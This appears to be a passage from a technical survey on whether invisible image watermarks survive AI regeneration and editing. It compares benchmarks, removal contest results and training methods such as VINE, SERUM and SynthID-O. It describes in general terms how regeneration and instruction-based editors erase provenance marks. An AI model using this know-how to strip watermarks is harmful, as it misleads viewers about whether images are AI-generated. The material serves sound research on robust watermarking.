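|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 1 | 4.3% | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Black-box | 2 | 6.3% | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| Black-box | 3 | 8.7% | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| Beige-box | 1 | 3.7% | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Beige-box | 2 | 5.0% | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Beige-box | 3 | 12.7% | 0.222 | 0.256 |

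The same team won both tracks, leaving 13 of 300 watermarks detectable in one and 11 in the other. Because so few were detected, image quality made up most of the score, accounting for about 91% of the winner's squared total in the black-box track.

The beige-box result is more striking because StegaStamp had kept more than 90% of its marks through every kind of regeneration in *WAVES*. The two findings are compatible, since the organisers had modified the mark and entrants could adapt their approach to each watermark. Entrants could also submit to the leaderboard up to five times a day, which gave them feedback that an outsider would lack if the provider kept its detector private. The contest therefore estimates what a skilled and determined group can do, but gives little indication of how often a mark disappears when somebody sharpens a photograph. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings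 for Content Provenance* makes the same distinction, noting that its own watermark tests measure survival under routine processing, not security against a motivated adversary. It adds that attack papers limit the claims any benchmark can support.

### Newer marks on the same tests

More recent evaluations use different watermarks and regenerating models. Aistov and colleagues tested Stable Signature and five watermarks embedded in the starting noise: Tree-Ring, the related RingID and METR, Gaussian Shading, and MaXsive, which adds an X-shaped template to help the detector align the image. They generated images from 1,000 DiffusionDB prompts and 1,000 MS-COCO captions, then regenerated the images with FLUX. At a 1% false alarm rate, the average detection rate on the DiffusionDB set fell from 97% to 51% after one regeneration and to 42% after repeated ones. The MS-COCO results were almost the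 same.

Few, if any, of the six watermarks scored close to the 51% average. Gaussian Shading and MaXsive withstood regeneration. If both stayed near 100%, the other four averaged about 27% after one regeneration and 13% after repeated ones. Regeneration also changed the images noticeably. A PSNR of 20 to 22 decibels means a typical difference of 8% to 10% of the brightness range.

Recent evidence is worse for post-hoc marks. In Abud and colleagues' benchmark, the regeneration that pushed most of these marks' payloads towards chance also brought their detection rates close to zero, whatever type of network the marks used. Robust-Wide was the most resilient, but it came close to Gaussian Shading only in tests without regeneration. The benchmark also reports detection at false alarm rates from one in ten to one in 100 million, which should make disputes like the one over Tree-Ring easier to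 settle.

One post-hoc mark seems to be an exception. In *SpecGuard*, Alam, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested their own watermark with the *WAVES* procedure and reported average detection of 98.2% after one diffusion pass, 99.2% after four, and 99.5% after a compression autoencoder. These results would be remarkable because the mark, with a PSNR of about 43 decibels, is as faint as those that regeneration almost always removed in 2023, and it hides its payload in fine detail.

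The scores that Alam and colleagues give for the three older marks match the published *WAVES* figures almost everywhere, so they probably copied them instead of rerunning the tests. In *WAVES*, one diffusion pass reduced image quality by a similar amount for all three marks, between 0.300 and 0.327, as one would expect if regeneration causes most of the loss. For SpecGuard the loss was 0.477. Either the regeneration was harsher or the scale was different, so SpecGuard's figures aren't directly comparable with the others. The 2023 theorems don't rule out a mark like this at moderate noise levels, but another group needs to test the claim.

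*BiSLW* (2026) also ranks its own mark first. The mark spreads its payload over both the broad and the fine patterns of the latent, and the paper measures bit accuracy as the noise rises from step 50 to step 500. HiDDeN, an early post-hoc mark, deteriorates badly. Stable Signature drops only moderately, which sounds much milder than the 0.1% detection rate in *WAVES*.

Part of the difference may come from the measures used. With a 48-bit payload such as Stable Signature's, keeping the false alarm rate to 0.1% requires at least 36 matching bits, or 75%. A mark with 65% bit accuracy would look only partly damaged on a chart, but its detector would catch roughly one image in ten. Even so, a detection rate of 0.1% implies bit accuracy very close to chance, so regeneration probably also destroyed more of the mark in one test than in the other.

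## How ordinary AI editing affects watermarks

An AI editor may redraw the whole picture even when someone asks only for a bluer sky or smoother skin. Unlike the entrants in "Erasing the Invisible", that person isn't trying to remove a watermark.

### Why untouched areas change too

InstructPix2Pix, an early open model that edits pictures from written instructions, works like this:

1. An encoder turns the user's picture into a latent.
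2. The program fills a second latent of the same size with random noise.
3. At each step, the network receives the noisy latent, the latent of the user's picture and the instruction, and removes some of the noise.
4. The decoder turns the finished latent into a new picture.

FLUX.1 Kontext, a newer open editor, works similarly. It places pieces of the encoded original next to pieces of the noisy new image and generates the result in 28 steps (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*). Neither editor copies any original pixels into its output, so even if the user asks only for a new sky, the editor also regenerates the house below it to match the original.

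*Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (Li, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,400 edits made with four open editors: FLUX.1 Kontext, InstructPix2Pix, Qwen Image Edit and SDXL-Turbo. Each picture was divided into a grid of blocks, and with each editor, the median edit changed pixels in every block. Even a rounding difference counted as a change, so the result doesn't show how large the changes were.

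Unlike ordinary noising and denoising, InstructPix2Pix and FLUX.1 Kontext give their networks the encoded picture without added noise, so Zhao and colleagues' theorem sets no minimum miss rate for these two editors. A watermark that survives the encoder could reach the new picture, although nothing in the editors' training favors reproducing it.

### W-Bench

Lu and colleagues built W-Bench to measure how watermarks fare under editing. It tests eleven existing post-hoc marks on 10,000 photographs, at 512 by 512 pixels and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. There are four kinds of editing:

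- Whole-image regeneration adds 60 to 240 steps of random noise and removes it, or uses inversion to find the noise.
- Global editing gives the model an instruction but no region. The editors are InstructPix2Pix, MagicBrush and UltraEdit.
- Local editing also gives the model a mask, which marks 10% to 60% of the picture for change. The editors are UltraEdit again and ControlNet-Inpainting.
- Image-to-video generation uses Stable Video Diffusion, and the detector checks every second frame from the 5th to the 19th.

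The table shows detection rates for six of the marks, averaged over the strengths tested, and the average for all eleven. PSNR measures how closely the marked photograph matches the unmarked one.

| Watermark | PSNR (decibels) | Random-noise regeneration | InstructPix2Pix | UltraEdit, no mask | UltraEdit, with mask | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS | 27.4 | 99.5% | 83.5% | 7.5% | 99.6% | 13.6% |
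| StegaStamp | 29.7 | 91.1% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 98.8% | 30.9% |
| SepMark | 35.5 | 61.2% | 87.7% | 51.8% | 92.9% | 8.8% |
| TrustMark | 41.3 | 9.2% | 77.7% | 43.5% | 76.6% | 39.6% |
| RivaGAN | 40.4 | 10.1% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 34.3% | 3.2% |
| EditGuard | 37.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Average of all eleven | | 36.7% | 45.6% | 21.0% | 52.6% | 10.7% |

UltraEdit offers the clearest comparison between global and local editing because the same model did both. The detectors found an average of 53% of the watermarks after local edits, which used a mask, and 21% after global edits, which did not. The two tests used different photographs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

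A watermark's resistance to regeneration is a poor predictor of its resistance to editing. MBRS watermarks survived regeneration almost perfectly, but UltraEdit without a mask removed more than 90% of them. TrustMark did badly under regeneration but survived more than three quarters of the InstructPix2Pix edits. One possible reason is that InstructPix2Pix receives the encoded image without noise, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

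StegaStamp and MBRS also change the photograph more than the other marks do. (Lu and colleagues' own watermark, VINE, beat all eleven in most of the tests while changing the picture less than either.)

SSL, which is not in the table, shows why the benchmark relies on detection rates. Its bit accuracy was higher than TrustMark's, but its detector often matched more than 70% of the payload in unmarked photographs. Its threshold therefore had to be very high, which made its detection rate lower than TrustMark's.

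Video generation was the hardest test, and no existing mark was detectable in more than 40% of the frames. Lu and colleagues attribute this to movement of the camera or objects, which changes the layout so that a pattern tied to the original layout no longer lines up.

### Which frequencies an edit removes

Lu and colleagues also tested how editing affects patterns of different sizes. They added a ring of constant value to a photograph's Fourier transform, which puts a regular pattern of waves into the picture. A larger ring adds finer waves, which have higher frequencies. They edited the photograph with and without the ring, then compared the Fourier transforms of the two results.

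Across 1,000 images, the AI editors mostly removed the rings at middle and high frequencies and left those at low frequencies largely intact. Pixelation and defocus blur had a similar effect, but JPEG compression and changes in colour saturation did not. A watermark that survives JPEG compression may therefore still fail after AI editing. Video generation removed the rings at every frequency.

Lu and colleagues suggest that text-to-image models mainly learn the overall content and structure of pictures, so they fail to reproduce finer patterns. The loss of finer patterns also fits a denoiser's tendency to preserve broad ones best. The experiment used artificial rings instead of real payloads, so its results indicate where a mark is most likely to survive but can't be used to predict a detection rate.

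### Starting-noise marks under prompt edits

W-Bench tests only watermarks that can be added to any photograph. Lee and Cho instead test eight latent watermarks, most of them embedded in the starting noise. They used five editing methods in which the user describes both the original picture and the desired one. They tested each pairing of watermark and editing method on 100 captions and five kinds of edit, such as swapping an object or changing the style.

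At a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, Tree-Ring's detector found its watermark in 63% to 80% of the edited images, depending on the editor. The detectors for the other seven watermarks found them in at least 98.6%. One of the seven was the pseudorandom code, which Zhang and colleagues had detected in only 14–16% of images after diffusion regeneration. The tests differ in many ways, but the main difference is the threshold, because Zhang and colleagues allowed only one false alarm in a million.

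The choice of editors may also favour these marks. One of the five methods, Prompt-to-Prompt with null-text inversion, estimates the picture's original noise, where the mark is stored, and generates the edit from it. None of the five is an instruction-following editor like FLUX.1 Kontext. Some of the edits were also slight. Those made with the FLUX image generator moved the picture much less towards the requested description than those made with Stable Diffusion 3.

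An edit can weaken a watermark even when the detection rate stays high. Lee and Cho measured the gap, in standard deviations, between the average detection scores of marked and unmarked images. For the six watermarks where they could measure this gap reliably, a single edit reduced it to 56–70% of its original size, although most of those watermarks stayed almost fully detectable.

The loss appeared when the researchers processed the edited images further. After one of seven distortions, such as JPEG compression or blur, the average detection rate was 36–47% for Tree-Ring and 80–93% for the pseudorandom code, while Gaussian Shading stayed above 99%. Over a chain of five edits, Tree-Ring's detection rate fell from 98% to 6%, while five of the other watermarks remained fully detectable.

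An edit can remove a watermark without changing the part of the picture where the detector is most sensitive. Lee and Cho found that the overlap between the changed areas and the sensitive ones added almost nothing to predictions of which watermarks survived.

### Results with newer editors

Wu and colleagues used FLUX.1 Kontext to edit images carrying one of three watermarks, VINE, TrustMark or SleeperMark (which a specially trained generator adds to its pictures). Whether the marks survived depended heavily on the edit requested. At a false alarm rate of 1%, instructions that changed the type of scene, such as turning a church into a gothic cathedral, left 34–42% of the marks detectable in pictures of churches and 16–24% in pictures of bedrooms. For everyday photographs, the instructions included changes of style or lighting and small additions such as a butterfly, and 61–75% of the marks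 remained detectable.

Each combination of mark and picture type had only 30 test images, so individual rates could easily be off by ten percentage points. The difference between editors is clearer. DiffusionCLIP, an older editor, left the same three marks detectable at least 95% of the time.

Wu and colleagues tried to recover the missing watermarks by retraining the VINE and TrustMark decoders on pictures edited with FLUX.1 Kontext, but detection hardly improved. They conclude that the edit had erased the information. That may be right, but the largest training set contained 3,200 edits of just 50 photographs, and the decoders memorised them. A decoder trained on more varied pictures might do better.

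Retraining the editor worked much better. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for losing the payload and adjusted only the last six of the 28 steps, when the layout is already settled. Detection rose to 98–100%, and the edits looked much the same as before. The retrained editor also preserved random payloads that were not in its training data, and it rarely caused false alarms on unmarked pictures. But Wu and colleagues trained a separate version for each watermark, so they haven't shown that one editor can preserve the watermarks of several companies.

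A watermark that survives an edit can also mislead viewers. In Li and colleagues' tests, the VINE and TrustMark decoders still read the original publisher's message in roughly a third of the checks on edits the publisher had never approved. The message correctly identified the picture's source, but a viewer might also take it as proof that nobody had altered the picture.

No one appears to have published measurements of how well hidden watermarks survive editing with the Gemini or GPT image models. The results for open editors can't be assumed to apply to these models, because survival varied so much even among the open editors.

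### Published tables without an experiment

Some papers on this subject contain tables of hypothetical results that could be mistaken for measurements. *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE under several diffusion editors. Its abstract refers to "the results", but its introduction describes the tables as "hypothetical but realistic". *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also describes its tables as hypothetical.

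Neither paper's numbers are evidence of how often a watermark survives editing, but readers can check the mathematical arguments without them. Other preprints on watermarks and diffusion editing share authors with these two, so it is worth making sure they document an experiment before using their numbers.

### Keeping the new background or restoring the old one

When a user edits only a selected region of an image, the software can either keep everything the model drew or copy the original pixels back outside the selection. This choice can determine whether a watermark survives, even though the two results may look the same.

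Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, using marks confined to one region of a picture, typically about a tenth of its area. They had a Stable Diffusion model repaint a second, randomly chosen region. They then scored each reading by how unlikely random bits would be to match the payload that well. A score of 3 means a chance of one in a thousand.

The strongest mark, MaskWM, scored 17 before editing and close to zero after the repainting, even when the repainted region barely overlapped the marked one or was some distance from it. When Yao and colleagues copied the original pixels back outside the repainted region, the score returned to between 15 and 17, so most of the loss had come from the redrawn background.

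Marks in areas with many edges fared slightly worse than marks in smooth areas, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding about fine patterns. This creates a trade-off for designers, who often hide marks in busy texture because people are less likely to notice them there.

W-Bench's local edits probably make invisible changes outside the mask, although W-Bench describes that area as unchanged. EditGuard's detector found almost none of its watermarks after those edits, whereas another study recovered EditGuard's full payload when the original background was copied back. Strong full-image watermarks such as StegaStamp still survived W-Bench's local edits.

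### Marks that report a region

Most detectors give one answer for the whole picture, but Watermark Anything scores how likely each pixel is to belong to a marked area and estimates each of the 32 payload bits at that pixel. The software can then outline the marked area and combine the bit estimates inside it. If someone pastes part of a marked picture into another, the detector can in principle show which part came from the marked one. If the whole picture was originally marked, a gap in the marked area suggests an edit.

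Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *ReliaGuard* how much this depends on the background. They made 900 edits to 300 pictures and saved each edit twice, once as the model's full output and once with the original background restored. They then used several systems to locate the edit. Overlap is the area shared by the true and predicted regions, divided by the area the two cover together.

| System | Overlap, old background restored | Overlap, full output kept | Untouched area wrongly flagged, full output kept |
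|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark Anything | 77.6% | 23.5% | 60.8% |
| StableGuard | 98.2% | 16.7% | 94.6% |
| EditGuard | 81.8% | 16.0% | 100% |
| GenPTW | 91.2% | 16.1% | 99.5% |
| ReliaGuard | 95.0% | 85.7% | 1.3% |

The edits covered 16% of the picture on average, so a system that flags everything gets an overlap of 16%. Three of the systems did little better than that once the background had been redrawn. The weakened signal looked like an edit across the whole picture, and in a sense the whole picture had been edited, although the user had asked for a change in only one place. *GenPTW* (2025) reports that its detector also often flags the entire image after instruction-based edits of a whole picture.

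Some watermarks' messages can be read even when the map is lost. After full redrawing, Watermark Anything recovered 90–99% of its payload bits from the pictures in which it found a message, and GenPTW recovered about 99%. The recovery rates for EditGuard and StableGuard were close to chance.

ReliaGuard does much better because Wang and colleagues adjust each marked picture so that its signal survives an autoencoder pass, and they train the detector on redrawn backgrounds. However, its mark is more visible, with a PSNR of about 33 decibels compared with 38 or 39 for Watermark Anything. Both of their main tests used Stable Diffusion models, so it remains unclear how well the method works with other kinds of editor.

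A detector's map of the watermarked region can also be misleading when it looks accurate. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Watermark Anything's map overlapped the marked region by only 29% before any editing, probably because the regions were small. After a model repainted exactly that region, the overlap rose to 91%, but the detector read the payload bits no better than chance. The map must have been responding to something other than a readable mark, perhaps the repainted texture.

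Gowal and colleagues list the handling of "fractional watermarks", where only part of an item is marked, as future work for SynthID.

### When the editor adds its own mark

A company that watermarks everything its image model produces will also watermark the photographs that people edit with it. Someone who removes a blemish from a real portrait may get back a picture with an AI watermark. The watermark correctly shows that the model generated those pixels, but it doesn't show that the model invented the person or the scene. The same thing happened to the photographs that Fernandez and colleagues upscaled, which picked up their decoder's payload.

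Such marking is spreading unevenly. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes a check of 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on social media. OpenAI's checking tool found SynthID in 36 of them and in none of the non-AI images. According to the paper, the share was low because the mark was still being rolled out and most of the pictures had not received it. A negative result therefore couldn't show whether a picture had lost its mark or never had one.

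Adding a new watermark to a picture that already has another company's may erase the old one or leave both in place. Abud and colleagues tested this by adding a second post-hoc mark with a random payload to watermarked pictures. Applying the same method twice effectively removed the first payload. When the two methods differed, the stronger mark often erased the weaker one, even if both changed the picture by a similar amount. Adding a post-hoc mark had almost no effect on marks built into the generation process.

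That immunity may not help much after a real edit, because the editor redraws the picture before adding its mark, and Abud and colleagues' test left out the redrawing. The result for applying the same method twice could matter more as companies adopt the same technology. If SynthID behaved that way, one company's editor would overwrite the payload that another company's generator had written.

Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026) also note in *Signpost Watermarking* that independently trained image watermarks interfere with each other surprisingly little, even though they weren't designed to coexist. They propose training watermarks to do so, so that one mark could act as a signpost showing a checker which other systems to look for.

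*Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information* (2025) points out that coexisting watermarks don't reliably show which came first. A picture with marks from companies A and B could have started with A and gone through B's editor, or the other way round. If a checker finds only B's mark, B's tool may have made the picture or only edited it. It may not have been the last tool used, because an open editor that adds no mark could have redrawn the picture afterwards and left B's mark readable.

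## Training a watermark to survive regeneration, and why the training set is never complete

Many of the watermarks that failed under AI editing had been trained only on damage such as cropping, compression and noise. To address this, several groups have added regeneration to the training, either directly or through a substitute that requires less computation.

### What the training objective promises

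Gowal and colleagues write out the objective for SynthID's encoder f and detector g. Training looks for the pair that minimises

average over x and τ of [ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked) ]

while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. The symbols have these meanings:

- x is an image of the kind the company wants to mark.
- τ is a transformation, such as a crop or a blur, which the program draws at random from a range that the developers have chosen.
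- ℓ is the penalty for a wrong verdict.
- d measures the visible difference between an image and its marked version, and ε is the most the developers will accept.

The first penalty is for missed watermarks and the second is for false alarms. Both apply after the transformation, so the detector also learns not to flag unmarked images that someone has cropped or compressed.

Suppose a detector catches 99.98% of marked images after the transformations it trained on, but misses every image that a certain editor has redrawn. If a tenth of the marked images in circulation pass through that editor, the detector catches only about 90% overall. Training would not have discouraged this, because it scores a watermark by its average performance on the chosen transformations, and the editor is not one of them. Two watermarks that do equally well on those transformations get the same score, even if only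 one survives the editor.

The average can also hide a failure within the chosen range. With 30 equally weighted transformations, a detector that fails completely on one and never on the others still catches 96.7% of the marks. A stricter objective would minimise the error on the worst transformation. According to Gowal and colleagues, that requires adversarial training, in which the program searches for the most damaging change at each step, and the problem remains largely unsolved. In theoretical work, Jeon and colleagues use a similarly strict standard called "compound robustness", which requires one code and one detector to work for every transformation in a specified family but doesn't cover transformations outside it.

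### StegaStamp's simulated camera

*StegaStamp* (2019) had a different purpose, to hide a link in a photograph so that a phone could read it from a print. Printing and photographing a picture thousands of times during training would be impractical, so a program simulates the process. It tilts the marked picture as if the camera were off to one side, blurs it, shifts its colours, adds noise and compresses it as a JPEG. The decoder then tries to read the payload.

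To improve the encoder, the program must calculate how a slightly different mark would have changed the decoder's errors. It can do this only if every simulated step is differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in the step's input changes its output. Many real processes, including physical printing, don't meet this requirement, so StegaStamp uses approximations of them.

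When the StegaStamp team trained versions of its model on only some kinds of simulated damage, those versions mostly resisted the kinds they were trained on, though training on geometric changes also helped against JPEG compression. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) points out that simulating damage with a series of image filters doesn't reproduce real lighting and shadows. Its own method uses 3D rendering in training and outperformed StegaStamp in many physical scenes.

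StegaStamp was trained without a diffusion model, yet detection of its watermark stayed above 90% after every kind of regeneration in *WAVES*. Its training could explain this, because it included blurring and tilting the images, which both penalise hiding the payload in fine detail. But the watermark is also unusually visible. In Gowal and colleagues' study, human raters found more added artefacts in StegaStamp's images than in those of any other method.

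Results from W-Bench, the editing benchmark by Lu and colleagues, help separate the two explanations. Another watermark, MBRS, trains on a mixture of real JPEG compression, simulated JPEG compression and undamaged images (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026, *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*). This training is much narrower than StegaStamp's, but the MBRS mark is slightly more visible even than StegaStamp's, and nearly all MBRS marks survived noising and denoising. So a strong mark can survive this kind of regeneration without varied training.

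However, a strong watermark doesn't always survive. UltraEdit without a mask removed far more of the MBRS marks than of the StegaStamp marks. Stable Signature is about as strong as StegaStamp, but it disappears when the generator's original autoencoder redraws the image.

A watermark doesn't always need to be strong. The base version of VINE, Lu and colleagues' watermark, used a perturbation about 3.5 times smaller than StegaStamp's and matched its 91% after noising and denoising. RivaGAN, at almost the same PSNR as VINE, scored 10%. StegaStamp's resistance therefore probably comes from both its strength and its training. A direct test would be to train StegaStamp at the same visibility without the simulated photography, but nobody appears to have published one.

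### VINE and blurring as a substitute for editing

Lu and colleagues wanted a watermark that survives AI editing, but found it nearly impossible to train one through a large editing model. A diffusion model may take 50 steps to produce a picture. To carry corrections from the detector back to the encoder, the program would have to store the intermediate results of every step, which can exceed the available memory.

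They looked for an operation that does similar damage with less computation. Their frequency experiment had shown that pixelation and defocus blur remove much the same patterns as AI editors do. So they added five kinds of blurring to the training, at varying strengths, so that the encoder would learn to put the payload in broad patterns.

Broad patterns are easier to see, so the researchers also replaced the usual encoder with a much more capable one based on SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates an image in a single step. A small network merges the 100-bit payload with the photograph, and SDXL-Turbo redraws the result. Extra connections carry detail past the compressed latent so that the output stays close to the original.

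The base version, VINE-B, is trained without an AI editor. A second version, VINE-R, is trained further with the editor InstructPix2Pix, using a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. The editor redraws the marked picture as usual, but when the program corrects the encoder, it treats the editor as if it had returned the picture unchanged. This saves memory but makes the corrections less accurate. Training doesn't converge if the shortcut is used from the start.

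Lu and colleagues also tested simpler versions to find out which parts helped. The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Version | PSNR (decibels) | Random-noise regeneration | InstructPix2Pix | UltraEdit, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple encoder, ordinary damage only | 38.2 | 54.6% | 64.2% | 32.6% |
| With blurring added | 35.9 | 86.9% | 81.0% | 62.1% |
| With blurring and InstructPix2Pix | 31.2 | 98.6% | 96.0% | 84.6% |
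| VINE-B | 40.5 | 91.0% | 96.3% | 80.9% |
| VINE-R | 37.3 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 86.9% |

Blurring alone nearly doubled detection after UltraEdit. It also made the perturbation about 30% larger, so part of the gain may come from a stronger mark. VINE-B's results are harder to explain by mark strength, because it is fainter than the first version in the table and does much better in all three tests.

SDXL-Turbo's pretraining mainly improved the quality of the watermarked images. When Lu and colleagues trained VINE-R's network from random weights instead of SDXL-Turbo's, detection hardly changed, but the PSNR fell to 35.2 decibels. This makes it less likely that VINE is robust only because its encoder and the editors learned from similar images.

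VINE-R was trained on one editor, InstructPix2Pix, but it also improved on others. Its detection rate was 6 points higher than VINE-B's after UltraEdit, 3 points higher after ControlNet-Inpainting, and 5 points higher after MagicBrush. MagicBrush is a further-trained version of InstructPix2Pix, so that gain is weaker evidence about unfamiliar editors. VINE-R's mark is also about 44% larger than VINE-B's, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to training.

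Image-to-video generation still defeated the watermark in most frames. VINE-B was detectable in 25% of them and VINE-R in 36%, compared with 40% for TrustMark, which had no special training for editing. A video model moves the camera and the objects, which blurring does not do. Newer editors are also difficult, as Wu and colleagues found when they edited VINE-marked pictures with FLUX.1 Kontext.

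### Methods that train on diffusion models

*Robust-Wide* (2024) included InstructPix2Pix in training before VINE did. It saves memory by computing only part of the gradient through the editor's steps. The payload stayed readable after three successive edits, and the mark also resisted inpainting and inversion-based editing, which were not part of its training. But those methods ran on Stable Diffusion, which InstructPix2Pix is also built on.

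Robust-Wide did less well in a more distant test, the benchmark by Abud and colleagues, where it fell behind Gaussian Shading under regeneration. Even so, Abud and colleagues credit stronger training on damaged images with a substantially better balance between quality and robustness.

*BiSLW* includes diffusion regeneration in its training, along with JPEG compression, blur, noise and cropping. The diffusion model stays fixed, and only the networks that embed and read the watermark are trained. Each training step applies one of the five at random, which limits the computation but means the networks never train on a combination. The noise-level results reported for BiSLW are for a kind of processing used in training, so they don't indicate how well the watermark would survive an unfamiliar regenerator.

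The most informative recent results come from a method that leaves regeneration out of its training. Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, add a fixed secret pattern A to the noise z from which a diffusion model starts:

new starting noise = √(1 − α) · z + √α · A

They usually set α to 0.5. They then train a small network to recognise the pattern's effect in the latent of the finished picture, so the detector needs no inversion. The training set has 15,000 marked images, some with everyday damage such as rotation and JPEG compression. The program more often selects the kinds of damage that the network currently handles worst.

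They tested the detector on seven settings of generative processing that it had not trained on. The table gives results for six of them at a 1% false alarm rate, with two other starting-noise watermarks for comparison.

| Processing | SERUM | GaussMarker | RingID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Light noising and denoising | 99.7% | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| Heavy noising and denoising | 88.5% | 9.7% | 32.6% |
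| Two heavy passes | 90.8% | 10.4% | 24.9% |
| CtrlRegen | 99.6% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| Image-to-video | 58.2% | 41.4% | 40.2% |

The CtrlRegen row is surprising, because Liu and colleagues had used that method to bring Tree-Ring down to 12%. RingID, a close relative of Tree-Ring, still reached 78% here, so this test may have been milder. SERUM's fixed pattern could also make certain layouts more likely, which CtrlRegen's guidance would then carry over to the new image.

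It isn't clear how much of SERUM's advantage comes from training on damaged images. A version trained only on undamaged images already detected 99.9% of the marks after JPEG compression and all of them after blurring, but only 15% after rotation. Adding damaged images to the training set raised detection after rotation to 99%. The mark's position in the starting noise may therefore explain much of its resistance to regeneration, with training helping most against geometric changes such as rotation. Kociszewski and colleagues didn't test the undamaged-only version against regeneration, which would have settled the question.

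The method may also reduce variety. With α at 0.5, the starting noises of any two marked images have a correlation of 0.5. Average FID rose only from 17.9 to 19.0, but FID compares whole collections of images, so it doesn't show whether pictures from the same prompt have become more alike, as they did with Gaussian Shading.

### What SynthID-O's results cover

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. It carries a 136-bit payload in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. They used 10,000 photographs and 30 transformations, including colour changes, noise, overlaid text or logos, quality loss, geometric changes and combinations of these. They chose transformations that people can easily make on a phone or computer and that leave the picture's content intact.

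At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O's detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each transformation varied at random, and 99.72% when every transformation was at its most severe. The next best method, Watermark Anything, found 90.6% and 83.4%. Human raters also judged that SynthID-O added the fewest visible artefacts, so its higher detection rates didn't come from a more visible mark.

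If the 30 transformations count equally, an average of 99.72% means that the worst of them left at least 91.6% of the marks detectable. The hardest category was combinations at full severity, where the detector found 98.1% of the marks and read 89% of the payload bits. SynthID-O has a detection score separate from its payload. Counting matching payload bits instead would have lowered the detection rate in that category to about 92%.

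None of the 30 transformations uses a generative model. Gowal and colleagues write that they tested for and "ensured" robustness against weak, off-the-shelf regenerators such as variational autoencoders, but they give no detection rate. They don't claim robustness to diffusion models or instruction-based editors. The results are strong evidence about how SynthID handles everyday processing, but they don't show how often it survives a diffusion pass.

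StegaStamp shows that a watermark can hold up well against regeneration and still be vulnerable to geometric changes such as rotation. In the same tests, its detector found every mark after added noise, but only 25% after geometric changes and about 15% when those changes were most severe.

### Is an incomplete list a problem?

Developers can't list every transformation an image might undergo, and even lists of ordinary ones are incomplete. Gowal and colleagues note that the tests for Gaussian Shading left out rotations and flips, while those for Stable Signature and *WAVES* left out several types of noise.

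Training a watermark detector on some distortions can also protect it against others that were left out. Bistroń and Piotrowski trained a detector on colour changes, blur and solarisation, an effect that inverts bright pixels. Its error rate under salt-and-pepper noise, which was not in the training, fell from 40% to 7.5%, but its error rate on slightly shrunken images rose from 23% to 37%. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether training on one distortion will help or hurt against another, so an incomplete training set is a reason to doubt a watermark and test it further, but it doesn't prove that the watermark will fail.

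The list of transformations to train on grows much faster when they are combined. Thirty transformations give 900 ordered pairs and 27,000 ordered triples, before any variation in strength. A mark can survive each transformation alone but fail after several in a row. SynthID-O's 98.1% on combinations, against 56% or less for its competitors, suggests that training can handle some difficult combinations without covering them all. In Lee and Cho's tests of chained AI edits, Tree-Ring almost disappeared, while most of the other marks survived.

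New generative models are a more serious problem. JPEG compression at a given setting will do the same damage in ten years as it does now, but Bistroń and Piotrowski argue that regeneration can get stronger without any extra effort from the user, because its strength depends on the quality of the model. Saberi and colleagues made a similar point about better denoisers, and Wu and colleagues found that marks survived an older editor far better than they survived FLUX.1 Kontext.

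New models won't necessarily be worse for watermarks, since a more faithful editor could make smaller changes to the parts of a picture that the user wants to keep. But a developer still can't include models that don't exist yet in the training set.

Training against more attacks can also make a watermark less reliable. *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* (2026) finds that when watermarks are trained jointly on ordinary distortions, regeneration and adversarial attacks, changing the decoder to handle all three lowers its accuracy on undamaged images. It also finds that training on several difficult attacks at once limits robustness to each. Its method, AdvMark, first trains mainly the encoder against adversarial attacks, then adjusts each marked image to withstand distortion and regeneration.

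Making a watermark more robust can also make it more visible. *WaterFlow* (2025), a different method from WaTeRFlow for video, reports nearly perfect detection after three generative attacks. The paper credits a training penalty that pushes the mark further from the values found in ordinary images, which also makes it more perceptible. Robustness can also limit how much data a watermark carries. As Bistroń and Piotrowski increased the payload of their test system from 64 to 16,384 bits, the average error rate after compression rose from 35% to 49%, which is almost chance.

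A larger encoder can reduce these trade-offs. VINE-B's watermark became fainter and more robust when Lu and colleagues gave the model a larger encoder. Bistroń and Piotrowski cite ChunkySeal, a system that increased its payload from 256 to 1,024 bits with little loss of quality or robustness. It needed an encoder about 90 times larger and marked all three colour channels instead of brightness alone. Companies with large computing budgets can therefore train watermarks to survive more transformations without making them more visible, but a larger encoder takes longer to mark each image.

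### Published images keep their old mark

A company that discovers a new regenerator can retrain its encoder and detector, but the new encoder will help only with future images, because pictures already online keep the mark they were made with. Gowal and colleagues therefore define a SynthID version by its encoder. They can update the detector continuously, but it must still recognise every version of the mark in circulation.

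Each old detector version that a company keeps running can add false alarms. If it runs five detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, up to 0.5% of unmarked images could trigger at least one. To keep the total at 0.1%, it could lower each detector's rate to 0.02%, but with stricter thresholds the detectors would miss more of the marks that regeneration has weakened. Running several detectors also takes more computation, and a new version may carry over a weakness from an old one.

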